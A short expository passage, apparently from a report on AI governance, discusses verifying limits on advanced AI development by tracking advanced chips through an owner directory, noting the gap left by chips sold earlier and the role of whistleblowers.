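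Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips instead of relying on searches for secret buildings. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories in 2023 that could make sufficiently advanced chips. Inspectors could count the chips each factory makes, record every later owner in a directory, and ask owners to show them randomly chosen chips. The main gap is the chips sold before such a directory existed. Shavit estimated that there were hundreds of thousands of these in 2023, and the number has grown greatly since.

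People may also reveal what the directory misses. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. A secret project would also need builders, suppliers and maintenance crews. Anyone involved could report it, but fewer people will know enough to do so as AI takes over more of the engineering.
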